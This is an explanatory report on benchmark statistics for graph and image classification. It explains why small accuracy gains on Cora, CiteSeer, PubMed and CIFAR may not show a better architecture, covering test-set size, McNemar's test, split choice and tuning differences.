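# Why small accuracy gains on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 often fail to show a better architecture

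## The five benchmarks and what an accuracy gain is taken to show

A neural network's architecture is the layers it contains and the way they connect. Researchers who propose a new architecture usually support it with a benchmark result. They train the new network and several existing ones (the baselines) on a public dataset, measure the share of held-back examples each network classifies correctly, and report the difference in accuracy. A very large number of these comparisons use one or more of five small datasets. Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed consist of scientific papers linked by citations, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of tiny photographs. The gains tend to run from a few tenths of a percentage point to a few points, and readers commonly take them to mean that the new architecture is better.

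A small accuracy gain sometimes does show a better architecture, but several other things can produce a gap of the same size. Seeing how requires some knowledge of what the datasets contain and what a difference of one percentage point on them means.

### Three citation graphs

In a citation graph each node is a paper and each edge a citation. A node also carries a list of numbers, its features, which record the words in the document, and a class, which is its research topic. The task, node classification, is to predict the topic from the words and the citations. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, give these figures (the last row follows from the others):

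| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Edges | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 |
| Features per node | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Training nodes | 140 | 120 | 60 |
| Validation nodes | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Test nodes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Nodes in none of the three sets | 1,068 | 1,707 | 18,157 |

Papers report different edge counts for the same dataset. For Cora, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) list 5,278 edges in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, while *A Binary Classification Social Network Dataset for Graph Machine Learning* (2025) lists 10,556. The second number is twice the first because PyG, a widely used software library for graph learning, counts every undirected edge once in each direction, as *Are Common Substructures Transferable?* (2026) explains alongside a PubMed count of 88,648. Cora is also reported with 5,429 edges,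 and the difference between that count and 5,278 probably comes from mutual or repeated citations that collapse into a single edge.

The three sets in the table are used for different purposes. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit the labels of the training nodes. Researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of the network, such as two with different learning rates, or to decide when to stop training. The test set should be used only at the end, to estimate accuracy on examples that played no part in any of those choices.

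Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*, chose 20 training nodes at random from each class and 1,000 test nodes. The split is called Planetoid, after their method. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, reused this split and added 500 validation nodes. On PubMed, the training labels cover only 0.3% of the graph, and the validation set holds eight times as many labels as the training set. The Planetoid split is one of many possible draws, and a different draw can put a different model first.

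In node classification on a single graph, a network that trains on the whole graph also sees the words and citations of the test papers, and only their labels are hidden. This setting is called transductive. In the inductive setting, the test examples are absent during training. Transductive comparisons are fair in that every competitor sees the same unlabeled nodes, but the score measures accuracy on papers already in the graph and is weak evidence of accuracy on papers that join it later. The choice of setting can also change the score a lot. Yang and colleagues built both versions of Planetoid, and on Cora the transductive one reached 75.7% against 61.2% for the inductive one. On CiteSeer and PubMed, the inductive version was slightly ahead.

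### Two sets of small images

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 6,000 images per class. The official split, which Krizhevsky describes on the datasets' home page, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images and the same split sizes but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images and 100 test images.

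Neither CIFAR-10 nor CIFAR-100 has an official validation set, so researchers who want one have to take it out of the training images. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) did this in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, holding back 5,000 images to decide how long to train. No rule requires this, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, describe tuning directly on the test set as common practice.

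### Three architectures

Three designs come up again and again on these benchmarks, partly as landmarks and partly as the baselines that newer designs have to beat.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the simplest graph neural network in wide use. Each layer replaces a node's representation with a weighted average of its own and its neighbors' representations, then applies a learned linear map and a nonlinearity. The averaging weight between nodes with *d* and *e* links, counting each node's link to itself, is fixed at 1/√(*d*·*e*) rather than learned. With two layers, a paper's representation can include information from papers up to two citations away.

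The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković and colleagues still averages over a node's neighbors, but it learns the weights. A small function scores each neighbor by comparing its representation with the node's own, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The version for Cora runs eight of these "attention heads" in parallel in its first layer.

The residual network (ResNet) of He and colleagues is an image network in which shortcuts add the input *x* of a block of layers to the block's result *F*(*x*). The block outputs *F*(*x*) + *x*, so it only has to learn a correction to *x*. He and colleagues introduced shortcuts because plain networks got worse with depth, even on the training images. On CIFAR-10, a plain 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one, while a 110-layer network with shortcuts trained well.

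### A gain, counted in test examples

On Cora, Kipf and Welling report 81.5% accuracy for GCN, the mean of 100 runs with different random initial weights. Veličković and colleagues report 83.0% for GAT, also over 100 runs, and say the 1.5-point improvement suggests that weighting neighbors unequally may help. The Cora test set has 1,000 nodes, so the improvement is 15 nodes. On CiteSeer the margin is 1.6 points, or 16 nodes. On PubMed the two networks tie at 79.0%.

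The 81.5% is copied from the published GCN results. Veličković and colleagues also ran their own GCN, widened to the same 64 hidden features as GAT, and it scored 81.4% on Cora, so the copying made little difference here. They measured the CiteSeer margin against their own GCN, which scored 70.9% there, compared with 70.3% for the published one.

The gain from using the citation graph at all is much larger than those 15 nodes. Kipf and Welling also trained a network that ignores the citations and classifies each paper by its words alone, and it got 55.1% on Cora. Their network that uses the graph classified 264 more nodes correctly, which is far too many for any of the explanations in the rest of this report to account for.

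Claimed gains on CIFAR tend to be smaller in percentage points, but each point represents more images because the test set is larger. *Residual Networks of Residual Networks* (2016), which adds further levels of shortcuts to ResNet, reduces the error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 5.43% to 5.08%. That is 0.35 points, or 35 images out of 10,000. The paper reports this as a 6.4% improvement, dividing the 0.35 by the baseline's error, and explains that it uses relative percentages because error rates had become so small and so similar. At 164 layers the relative gain is 4.1%, or about 20 images.

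### How much room is left

Gains are this small partly because many models score close together on these benchmarks. Luo and colleagues compiled and re-ran results for three classic graph neural networks and seven graph transformers (networks in which every node can attend to every other, not only its neighbors). Scores ranged from 80.9% to 85.1% on Cora, 70.6% to 73.1% on CiteSeer, and 78.8% to 81.1% on PubMed. Designs from most of a decade therefore differ by at most 42, 26 and 23 test nodes, respectively.

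Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (November 2026) give a stronger example in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* They used a fixed formula to mix each paper's word features with those of its neighbors twice, then trained only a linear classifier on the result. It scored 82.0% on Cora, 72.3% on CiteSeer and 79.7% on PubMed, inside all three bands and above the published GCN on all three graphs.

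Accuracy on the two image benchmarks is already close to its ceiling. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large image model trained on unlabeled pictures. A linear classifier on its frozen features gets 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100, so it misclassifies about 40 and 400 test images, respectively. Five other large pretrained models in the same comparison score between 99.3% and 99.5% on CIFAR-10, a range of 20 images. A small network trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR training images has more room to improve, and architecture papers often use this setup. Still, the best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019 already scored 98.4%.

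None of this has driven the datasets out of use. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, extracted 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers and found that researchers still actively use the field's legacy datasets. *Graph Navier Stokes Networks* (2026) sets a new graph architecture against more than thirty baselines on eight datasets, and Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed are three of the eight. For images, *Tucker Attention* (2026) includes both CIFAR sets in its tests of a new attention mechanism. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) a new image transformer and its closest rival tie at 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and stand at 84.3% and 84.1% on CIFAR-100, a difference of 20 images. (The main claim there concerns how stable the predictions are when an image shifts, so the near-tie does it no harm.)

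These benchmarks probably remain in use largely because they are convenient. Kipf and Welling's GCN trained on Cora in four seconds, and a new result on an old dataset can be compared directly with many published ones.

### What a reported gap consists of

When a gap amounts to 15 nodes or 35 images, one has to ask what else could have moved that many. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, put the question for graph networks as a choice between two explanations: a superior architecture, or better-tuned training that favored the new model. Recht and colleagues did something similar for a different quantity, the drop in accuracy between an old test set and a new one. They wrote the drop as a sum of three parts (adaptation to the old test set, a change in the kind of images, and sampling error) and then asked which part the data pointed to. The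 same kind of bookkeeping works for the gap between two models:

reported gap = architecture effect + tuning difference + recipe difference + luck of the split + luck of the seed + gain from test-tuning

Reported accuracy gains are meant to show an architecture effect. This is the average difference in accuracy that would remain between two networks, over many splits and seeds, if both had the same training and the same amount of tuning.

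A tuning difference means that researchers tried more hyperparameter configurations (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers) for one model than for the other. The training recipe is everything about training apart from the architecture, including data augmentation, regularization, pretraining, the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). The two networks behind the 15-node gap on Cora had different recipes. According to Shchur and colleagues, the original GCN trained for at most 200 epochs and GAT for up to 100,000, with different rules for stopping early.

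Luck of the split is the effect of which examples are in the training and test sets. Testing both models on the same split removes the part of this luck that they share, but a split can still suit one model better than the other. Luck of the seed is the effect of the random choices in a training run, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Test-tuning means choosing hyperparameters, checkpoints or seeds by their accuracy on the test set.

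Results for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 suggest how much the training recipe can matter. He and colleagues report an error of 6.43%, the best of five runs, with a mean of 6.61%. *Residual Networks of Residual Networks* used a ResNet of the same depth and basic design as its baseline and reports an error of 5.43%. That one-point difference is nearly three times the 0.35 points the paper attributes to its new shortcuts. Longer training is the likely cause. He and colleagues trained for about 164 epochs (64,000 steps of 128 images), while the later paper's CIFAR-100 runs lasted 500. Because the later paper trained its own baseline, the recipe difference did not affect its 0.35-point gain. If it had copied the 6.43% instead, the reported gain would have been 1.35 points with no change to the architecture.

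If one turns the published baseline into the published new model by changing one thing at a time, the changes in accuracy add up exactly to the gap between the two, but the size of each depends on the order. Attention over neighbors, for example, might help a poorly regularized network and do nothing for a well regularized one. The architecture effect would then be large if attention were added before the regularization was improved, and zero if it were added afterward. The definition above therefore has to fix the recipe and the tuning, and two careful studies that fix them differently can disagree about the same pair of architectures without either being mistaken.

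Luck is as likely to favor the baseline as the new model, at least until authors decide which results to write up. Tuning, recipe and test-tuning usually favor the new model, because its authors have more reason to work on improving it than the baseline.

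## How the size of the test set limits what a gap can show

A test set is a sample, so a network's accuracy on Cora's 1,000 test papers is an estimate of its accuracy on similar papers. A different 1,000 papers would give a slightly different number. How much it varies depends mostly on the number of test examples, and a reader can estimate this variation from a published table without running any experiments.

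### The standard error of one accuracy

Suppose a trained network is right on a share *p* of all the examples it could meet, and the test set consists of *n* such examples drawn independently. Score each test example 1 if the network gets it right and 0 if not. One score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of correct answers has variance *n*·*p*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The square root gives the standard error of the accuracy:

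√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95% of test sets give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the network's true accuracy *p*. For a network at 82% on Cora, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000), or 1.2 points, and the 95% interval is about ±2.4 points. At 95% on CIFAR-10, the standard error is 0.22 points and the interval is ±0.43. At 80% on CIFAR-100, the standard error is 0.40 points and the interval is ±0.78. CIFAR-100 has as many test images as CIFAR-10, but its interval is wider because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. A test set ten times as large makes the interval only about three times narrower.

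The formula closely matches the exact intervals that Recht and colleagues calculated for real networks. For a 110-layer ResNet that scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10, they calculated an interval of 93.0% to 93.9%, and the formula gives ±0.48 percentage points.

Averaging over many training runs does little to narrow these intervals. Kipf and Welling's 81.5% for GCN on Cora is a mean of 100 runs, but all 100 networks classified the same 1,000 nodes. Averaging removes most of the variation due to random initial weights, but most of the variation due to the choice of test nodes remains.

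### Two models on the same test examples

A common way to judge a gap is to check whether the intervals around the two accuracies overlap. On Cora, the intervals for GCN (79.1% to 83.9%) and GAT (80.7% to 85.3%) overlap heavily, but this does not show that GAT's 1.5-point lead is noise. Raschka (2018) points out in *Algorithm Comparison* that checking for overlap is much like running a test for the difference of two proportions. That test assumes that each model had its own independent test set. Under that assumption, the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of a single accuracy, or 1.7 points on Cora, and a gap has to reach about 3.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. Checking that the intervals don't overlap at all is stricter and requires a gap of about 4.8 points.

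In practice both networks classify the same nodes, so their scores are not independent. If the test set contains many easy nodes, both scores rise and the gap barely changes. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) describes this lack of independence as a flaw in the two-proportion test and corrects it by computing the standard error from the examples on which the models disagree.

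The correction works because a node that both networks get right adds one to both scores, and a node that both get wrong adds nothing to either. Neither kind affects the gap. The gap comes entirely from the *b* nodes that only the new network gets right and the *c* nodes that only the baseline gets right, and it equals (*b* − *c*)/*n*. If the two networks are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. Over *b* + *c* tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*). McNemar's test squares the observed difference and divides it by the square of that standard deviation:

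χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*)

With equally accurate networks, χ² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if the networks were equally accurate. Here are two ways in which a 1.5-point gap on Cora and a 0.3-point gap on CIFAR-10 could arise:

| Gap | Only the new model right | Only the baseline right | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
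| Cora, 15 nodes | 40 | 25 | 3.46 | 0.06 |
| Cora, 15 nodes | 20 | 5 | 9.00 | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, 30 images | 140 | 110 | 3.60 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 30 images | 65 | 35 | 9.00 | 0.003 |

Dietterich's version of the test subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, because the counts are whole numbers. This raises the two Cora p-values to 0.08 and 0.005, which doesn't change either conclusion.

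The strength of the evidence from a 15-node gap depends on how often the two networks disagree. The gap is significant at the 5% level only if they disagree on at most 57 of the 1,000 nodes. An accuracy table gives the gap, *b* − *c*, but not the number of disagreements, *b* + *c*, so a reader who has only the table cannot run the test.

### How often models disagree

Measurements on image models give some idea of *b* + *c*. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Averaged over all 2,145 pairs, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have agreed on 62%. All 66 models classified 27.8% of the images correctly and all 66 misclassified another 4.7%, so those images could not separate any two of the models.

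Mania and colleagues ran an automated search over network designs for CIFAR-10 and compared 20 randomly chosen configurations, whose accuracy averaged 96.8%. Pairs agreed on 97.5% of the test images, so a typical pair differed on about 250 of the 10,000 images. If their errors had been independent, a pair at that accuracy would have differed on about 620.

In both datasets, then, real models disagreed roughly 40% as often as models with independent errors would have. Since the standard error of a gap grows with the square root of the number of disagreements, shared errors shrink it by a little over a third. A paired comparison can therefore resolve gaps about a third smaller than the two-proportion test can. (Mania and colleagues measured similarity for another purpose, to explain why heavy reuse of a test set does less damage than theory predicts.)

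The 40% figure is only a rough guide to any particular comparison. The CIFAR-10 configurations came from one search and shared most of their ingredients, so two networks built on different principles may disagree more, while two variants of one network may disagree less. Mania and colleagues also left open whether the similarity extends beyond image classification, so applying the figure to citation graphs is a guess.

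### The smallest gap each benchmark can resolve

With that guess, the results for all five benchmarks are as follows, in percentage points. "Shared errors" means that the two models disagree 40% as often as they would if their errors were independent.

| Benchmark (accuracy) | Standard error of one accuracy | 95% interval | Smallest significant gap, independent errors | Smallest significant gap, shared errors | True gap detected four times in five, shared errors |
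|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (82%) | 1.2 | ±2.4 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| CiteSeer (71%) | 1.4 | ±2.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| PubMed (79%) | 1.3 | ±2.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (95%) | 0.22 | ±0.43 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 (80%) | 0.40 | ±0.78 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The last column accounts for how an observed gap varies around the true one. If a new network's true advantage on Cora were exactly 2.1 points, the observed gap would fall short of 2.1 about half the time, and those comparisons would miss the improvement. For a comparison to detect the improvement four times in five, the true advantage has to be about 2.8 standard errors of the gap instead of 1.96. Statisticians call this the minimum detectable effect. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), which applies it to compressed language models, recommends fixing this number before running the benchmark, using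 the size of the test set and a cautious guess at the disagreement rate.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) does the same calculation for systems that answer questions about videos. With 200 test questions, the detectable gaps were between 8.3 and 10.4 points, while the published gains were between 1 and 5. The paper also warns that a finding of "no significant difference" on such a small test set shows very little, because the test would usually miss a real gain of a few points.

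Comparisons on citation graphs have a similar limit. The ten models that Luo and colleagues compiled span 2.5 points on CiteSeer and 2.3 on PubMed, which is about the smallest gap that a single comparison can establish. On Cora they span 4.2 points, which is enough to separate the best model from the worst but not models that rank next to each other. GAT's 1.5-point lead over GCN could be established only if the two networks shared considerably more of their errors than image models typically do. GCN's 26-point lead over a network that ignores the citations is far larger than any of these limits.

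CIFAR-10 can resolve smaller gaps, but the claimed gains are smaller too. *Residual Networks of Residual Networks* reports a gain of 0.35 points over its own 110-layer baseline. This gain would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 320 images. At their accuracies, the 40% figure gives an estimate of about 400.

*The Statistical Resolution of Node-Classification Benchmarks*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2027, similarly finds that most published gaps on the standard graph benchmarks are too small for those benchmarks to resolve (cited in Podstawski, 2026, *Big Claims, Small Margins*). A one-point gain on Cora can still be real, and consistent gains across many datasets can add up to evidence that no single dataset provides.

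### Test nodes that cite one another

All of these calculations assume that the test examples are independent, which is a reasonable approximation for CIFAR images but doubtful for papers in a citation graph. Papers that cite each other tend to share a topic and vocabulary, so a network that misclassifies one is likely to misclassify the other.

*Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that relies on the correlation between errors on neighboring nodes. The method trains a simple classifier that ignores the citations, measures its errors on the labeled nodes, spreads those errors along the edges to correct the predictions for unlabeled nodes, and then smooths the predictions over the graph. With 60% of the nodes used for training, its best version beat the best graph neural network by 1.09 points on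 Cora but trailed it by 0.69 on CiteSeer and 0.30 on PubMed. The error-spreading step can help only if neighboring nodes have similar errors. However, because the simple classifier ignores the citations, its errors may be more or less correlated than those of a graph neural network.

Wang, Neville and colleagues (2011), in *Correcting Bias in Statistical Tests for Network Classifier Evaluation*, derived what correlated errors do to the variance of an accuracy. If errors on linked test nodes have correlation *ρ* and errors on unlinked nodes are independent, the variance is

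(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × (1 + *ρ*·|*L*|/*n*)

Here |*L*| counts each link between test nodes once in each direction, so |*L*|/*n* is the average number of other test nodes that a test node links to. Dividing *n* by the second factor gives an effective sample size, the number of independent nodes that would carry as much information.

If Cora's test nodes were a random draw from the graph, each would link to about 1.4 other test nodes. The value of *ρ* is uncertain, but if it were 0.3, the second factor would be 1.43. The 1,000 nodes would then be equivalent to about 700 independent ones, and the standard error of the accuracy would rise from 1.2 to about 1.5 points. PubMed's 1,000 test nodes are a small part of a large graph, so a random test node would link to only 0.2 others, and the same *ρ* would give an effective size of about 940.

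A gap is weaker evidence if one network's *advantage* over the other clusters in the same way. It may well do so, since attention could help on a whole group of papers that cite each other and make no difference elsewhere. The same algebra then applies to the node-by-node differences, and χ² is divided by the second factor. With a factor of 1.43, the p-value for 40 disagreements against 25 rises from 0.06 to 0.12, and for 20 against 5 from 0.003 to 0.012. Even these p-values may be too low, because the formula counts only direct links, while a two-layer network mixes information from papers two citations apart, so its errors could be correlated over that distance too.

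### A better trained network or a better method

McNemar's test compares two networks that have already been trained. A paper about a new architecture makes the broader claim that networks of that kind will usually be better when someone trains them again.

Dietterich illustrates the distinction with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells ships one trained classifier, so it needs to know how accurate that classifier will be on new cells. A company that sells an email program with a learning junk filter ships the learning method, which trains again for each user, so it needs to know which method usually learns better. A claim about an architecture is like a claim about the junk filter's learning method, because it has to hold when the training examples and initial weights change. McNemar's test on one pair of networks measures neither kind of variation,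 so Dietterich recommends it only when there is reason to think both are small. Of the five tests Dietterich compared, though, it was the only one with an acceptable rate of false alarms when each method can be trained only once.

Suppose one trained GAT correctly classifies 20 Cora test papers that one trained GCN gets wrong, and the GCN correctly classifies 5 that the GAT gets wrong. Apart from the problem of linked nodes, this is good evidence that this GAT would do better than this GCN on other papers like the test papers. It is much weaker evidence that attention over neighbors helps, because retraining both networks from new random weights could produce quite different counts.

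Repeating the training on a fixed test set shows how much accuracy varies between runs, but not how much it would vary with different test nodes. On one fixed split of Cora, Podstawski compared the best published result for a method based on a language model, 84.2%, with a baseline that needs little computation and scored 82.0% over four runs. Accuracy varied little between runs for both methods, so the gap was statistically significant. But Podstawski acknowledges that this kind of significance test leaves out the variation from drawing different test nodes.

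## How the choice of split changes which model wins

A new split of a citation graph changes both the test papers and the labeled papers each network learns from. The Planetoid split has only 140 training papers on Cora, 120 on CiteSeer and 60 on PubMed, so their positions in the graph affect accuracy, more for some architectures than for others.

### How a split comes to suit one architecture

A two-layer GCN classifies a paper using only the words of papers within two citations of it, so if the nearest labeled paper is three citations away, GCN uses no words from any labeled paper. *Predict Then Propagate* (Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) introduced APPNP, a network with a longer reach, and compared it with GCN on papers at different distances from the training set. APPNP's lead tended to grow with distance. GCN therefore compares better with APPNP on a split whose labeled papers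 are close to most of the graph than on one that leaves whole regions far from any label.

With a fixed split, every new model is scored on the same arbitrary choice of training and test examples. Suppose that the Planetoid split raises or lowers each architecture's score by about 0.5 points relative to the others, and that ten architectures are equally good. The top scorer of the ten would beat their average by about 0.8 points, and the top scorer of a hundred would beat theirs by about 1.25. These leads would disappear on a fresh split, but researchers have reused this one since 2016. Authors keep the variants that score well on it, readers mostly see designs that beat the published numbers, and later designs build on the winners. Shchur and colleagues wrote that such a setup "favors the model that overfits the most".

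### Four networks on two splits

To show the effect, Shchur and colleagues trained four networks on the Planetoid split and then on one other random split with the same numbers of training, validation and test papers. Besides GCN and GAT they used MoNet, which learns the shape of its averaging filter, and GraphSAGE, which combines a node's own representation with a summary of its neighbors (here the largest value in each position, "max pooling"). Accuracies are in percent:

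| | Cora, Planetoid | Cora, other split | CiteSeer, Planetoid | CiteSeer, other split | PubMed, Planetoid | PubMed, other split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | **79.0** | 69.5 | **68.6** | **79.0** | 69.5 |
| GAT | **82.8** | 77.9 | **71.0** | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | **70.7** |
| GraphSAGE, max pooling | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

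On the Planetoid split, GAT wins on Cora and CiteSeer, and GCN wins on PubMed. On the other split, GCN wins on Cora and CiteSeer, and MoNet wins on PubMed. Max-pooling GraphSAGE comes last on Cora and CiteSeer on both splits.

All four networks lost at least 2.9 points of accuracy on Cora when the split changed. Comparing them on one common split cancels that shared loss. But GAT lost 4.9 points, 2.0 more than GCN, which turned its 0.9-point lead over GCN into a 1.1-point deficit.

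New test papers alone could explain a swing of that size. Even allowing for the errors the two models share, the standard error of a gap on Cora is about 1.1 points, so gaps measured on two separate test sets will typically differ by about 1.5 points. On PubMed, GCN dropped 9.5 points, roughly five times what new test papers would typically produce, so most of that drop must come from the labeled papers. Shchur and colleagues call the second split random but do not say how they picked it. The table shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

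### One hundred splits and one training procedure

In their main experiment, Shchur and colleagues drew 100 random splits of each of eight graphs and trained every model from 20 random initializations on each split, for a total of 2,000 runs per model on each graph. The graphs were Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, a larger version of Cora with 67 topics, two co-author networks, and two networks of products that Amazon customers buy together. Each split had 20 training nodes and 30 validation nodes per class, and all remaining nodes went into the test set.

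Each model kept the layers, activation functions and dropout placement from its original publication, but all used the same training procedure, including the optimizer and stopping rule. Training stopped once the validation loss had gone 50 epochs without improving, and the model returned to the weights with the lowest loss. The search grid covered four hidden sizes, five learning rates, seven dropout rates and seven strengths of L2 regularization (a penalty on large weights), or 980 combinations. GAT's grid was seven times as large because it has a second dropout rate, for its attention weights, with seven values of its own. A common cap on the number of trainable weights then removed some combinations for every model.

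The comparison also included four simpler methods. Two of them, logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), see only the words. Two versions of label propagation see only the citations and pass known labels along them. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation on the three citation graphs, and each model's average rank over all eight graphs, where 1 is best and 10 is worst:

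| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Average rank, eight graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 ± 1.3 | 71.9 ± 1.9 | 77.8 ± 2.9 | 2.3 |
| MoNet | 81.3 ± 1.3 | 71.2 ± 2.0 | 78.6 ± 2.3 | 2.7 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | 79.2 ± 7.7 | 71.6 ± 1.9 | 77.4 ± 2.2 | 2.7 |
| GAT | 81.8 ± 1.3 | 71.4 ± 1.9 | 78.7 ± 2.3 | 3.6 |
| GraphSAGE, mean pooling | 77.9 ± 2.4 | 68.6 ± 2.4 | 76.5 ± 2.4 | 5.2 |
| GraphSAGE, max pooling | 76.6 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 2.3 | 76.1 ± 2.3 | 6.4 |
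| Label propagation, normalized | 73.9 ± 1.6 | 66.7 ± 2.2 | 72.3 ± 2.9 | 7.4 |
| Label propagation | 74.4 ± 2.6 | 67.8 ± 2.1 | 70.5 ± 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Logistic regression | 57.1 ± 2.3 | 61.0 ± 2.2 | 64.1 ± 3.1 | 8.8 |
| MLP | 58.2 ± 2.1 | 59.1 ± 2.3 | 70.0 ± 2.1 | 8.8 |

Averaged over 100 splits, GAT's lead over GCN on Cora falls from the published 1.5 points to 0.3. GAT trails GCN by 0.5 points on CiteSeer and leads by 0.9 on PubMed. Using the citations at all still adds more than 20 points of accuracy on Cora.

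On PubMed, most of the variation between splits came from which 60 papers carried training labels and which 90 served for validation. Each test set held about 99% of the graph, so the test papers were nearly the same in all 100 splits. GCN's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across these splits, compared with 0.5 over repeated runs on the Planetoid split.

GCN had the best average rank, mostly because of its results on the five less familiar graphs, where it beat GAT every time. GAT was ahead on two of the other three, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. On the graph of Amazon photo products, the graph networks had similar median scores, but 138 of GAT's 2,000 runs scored below 40% accuracy, which lowered its mean from about GCN's 91.2% to 85.7%. Tuning may explain some of these differences. Shchur and colleagues chose each model's hyperparameters for their average accuracy on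 Cora and CiteSeer and reused them on the other six graphs, and settings that suit a graph with six or seven topics may not suit one with 67.

*Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* also doesn't say whether the average accuracy used to choose hyperparameters was validation or test accuracy, which a study that criticizes evaluation practice should have reported. If it was test accuracy, the models were tuned on test data, and their Cora and CiteSeer results are probably all slightly too high. Validation accuracy would also leak some test information, because a paper used for validation in one random split is a test paper in most of the others. The same rule applied to every model, so it gives GCN no obvious advantage, and PubMed and the other five graphs weren't used to choose hyperparameters.

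### Gains that vanished and one that stayed

Klicpera and colleagues ran a similar study in the same year while proposing their own method, APPNP. Two of the three also worked on the 100-split study, so the two studies are not independent. APPNP first predicts each paper's topic from its words alone. It then repeats one step ten times, replacing each paper's prediction with 90% of a weighted average over its neighborhood plus 10% of its original prediction. Retaining some of the original prediction lets information travel ten citations without every paper's prediction converging to the same average. The extra steps add no trainable weights.

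Every model ran 100 times, with five initializations on each of 20 splits. The splits varied which of the non-test papers carried labels. The test papers stayed the same and were used only once, for the final figures. Each model's hyperparameters came from a grid search on two of the four graphs, and all models used the same stopping rule.

Under this protocol, a tuned GCN trailed in only two of its 16 comparisons with four newer models. Klicpera and colleagues concluded that the advantages in recent publications "practically vanish", which is a little too strong, since GAT kept a lead of nearly one point over the tuned GCN on one citation graph. They also changed the tuning, the stopping rule and the number of splits together, so the result doesn't show how much of the earlier gains came from a lucky split. Tuning probably explains a good part of the result, because the tuned GCN beat a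 GCN with its original settings by 1.0 to 1.9 points on the same splits of the citation graphs.

APPNP beat every competitor on all four graphs, with p-values below 0.05 in a paired test over the runs, but the evidence is much stronger on PubMed than on CiteSeer. On PubMed, APPNP scored 79.7% against 78.7% for the tuned GCN on over 18,000 test papers, a gap well beyond sampling error. On CiteSeer, it led by 0.33 points, which is two papers out of 610. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.018 there, but it measures variation between runs, and two papers are far too few to show that the lead would hold on other test papers.

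### Accuracies that cannot share a table

Planetoid is only one of the conventions now in use. Papers report "accuracy on Cora" under at least these, where three numbers with slashes are the percentages of nodes for training, validation and testing:

| Convention | Training labels, Cora | Training labels, PubMed | Test papers, Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetoid: 20 per class, 500 validation, 1,000 test | 140 | 60 | 1,000 |
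| 20 per class, 30 per class validation, rest test, largest connected component | 140 | 60 | 2,135 |
| 10/10/80 | about 270 | about 1,970 | about 2,170 |
| 48/32/20 | about 1,300 | about 9,460 | about 540 |
| 50/25/25 | about 1,350 | about 9,860 | about 680 |
| 60/20/20 | about 1,620 | about 11,830 | about 540 |

The stated split ratios can be misleading. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* (Jami, Altstidl and colleagues, 2026) reports that one influential protocol was described as 60/20/20 when its splits were closer to 50/30/20.

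Splits differ in how many labels they use for training, and this affects accuracy much more than most changes of architecture do. Kipf and Welling's GCN scored 79.0% on PubMed with 60 training labels, while Jami and colleagues trained a GCN on half the graph and got 86.9%. In the ten-model comparison by Luo and colleagues, the best PubMed score is 81.1%. If the 86.9% were copied into that comparison, GCN, the oldest network in it, would win by almost six points.

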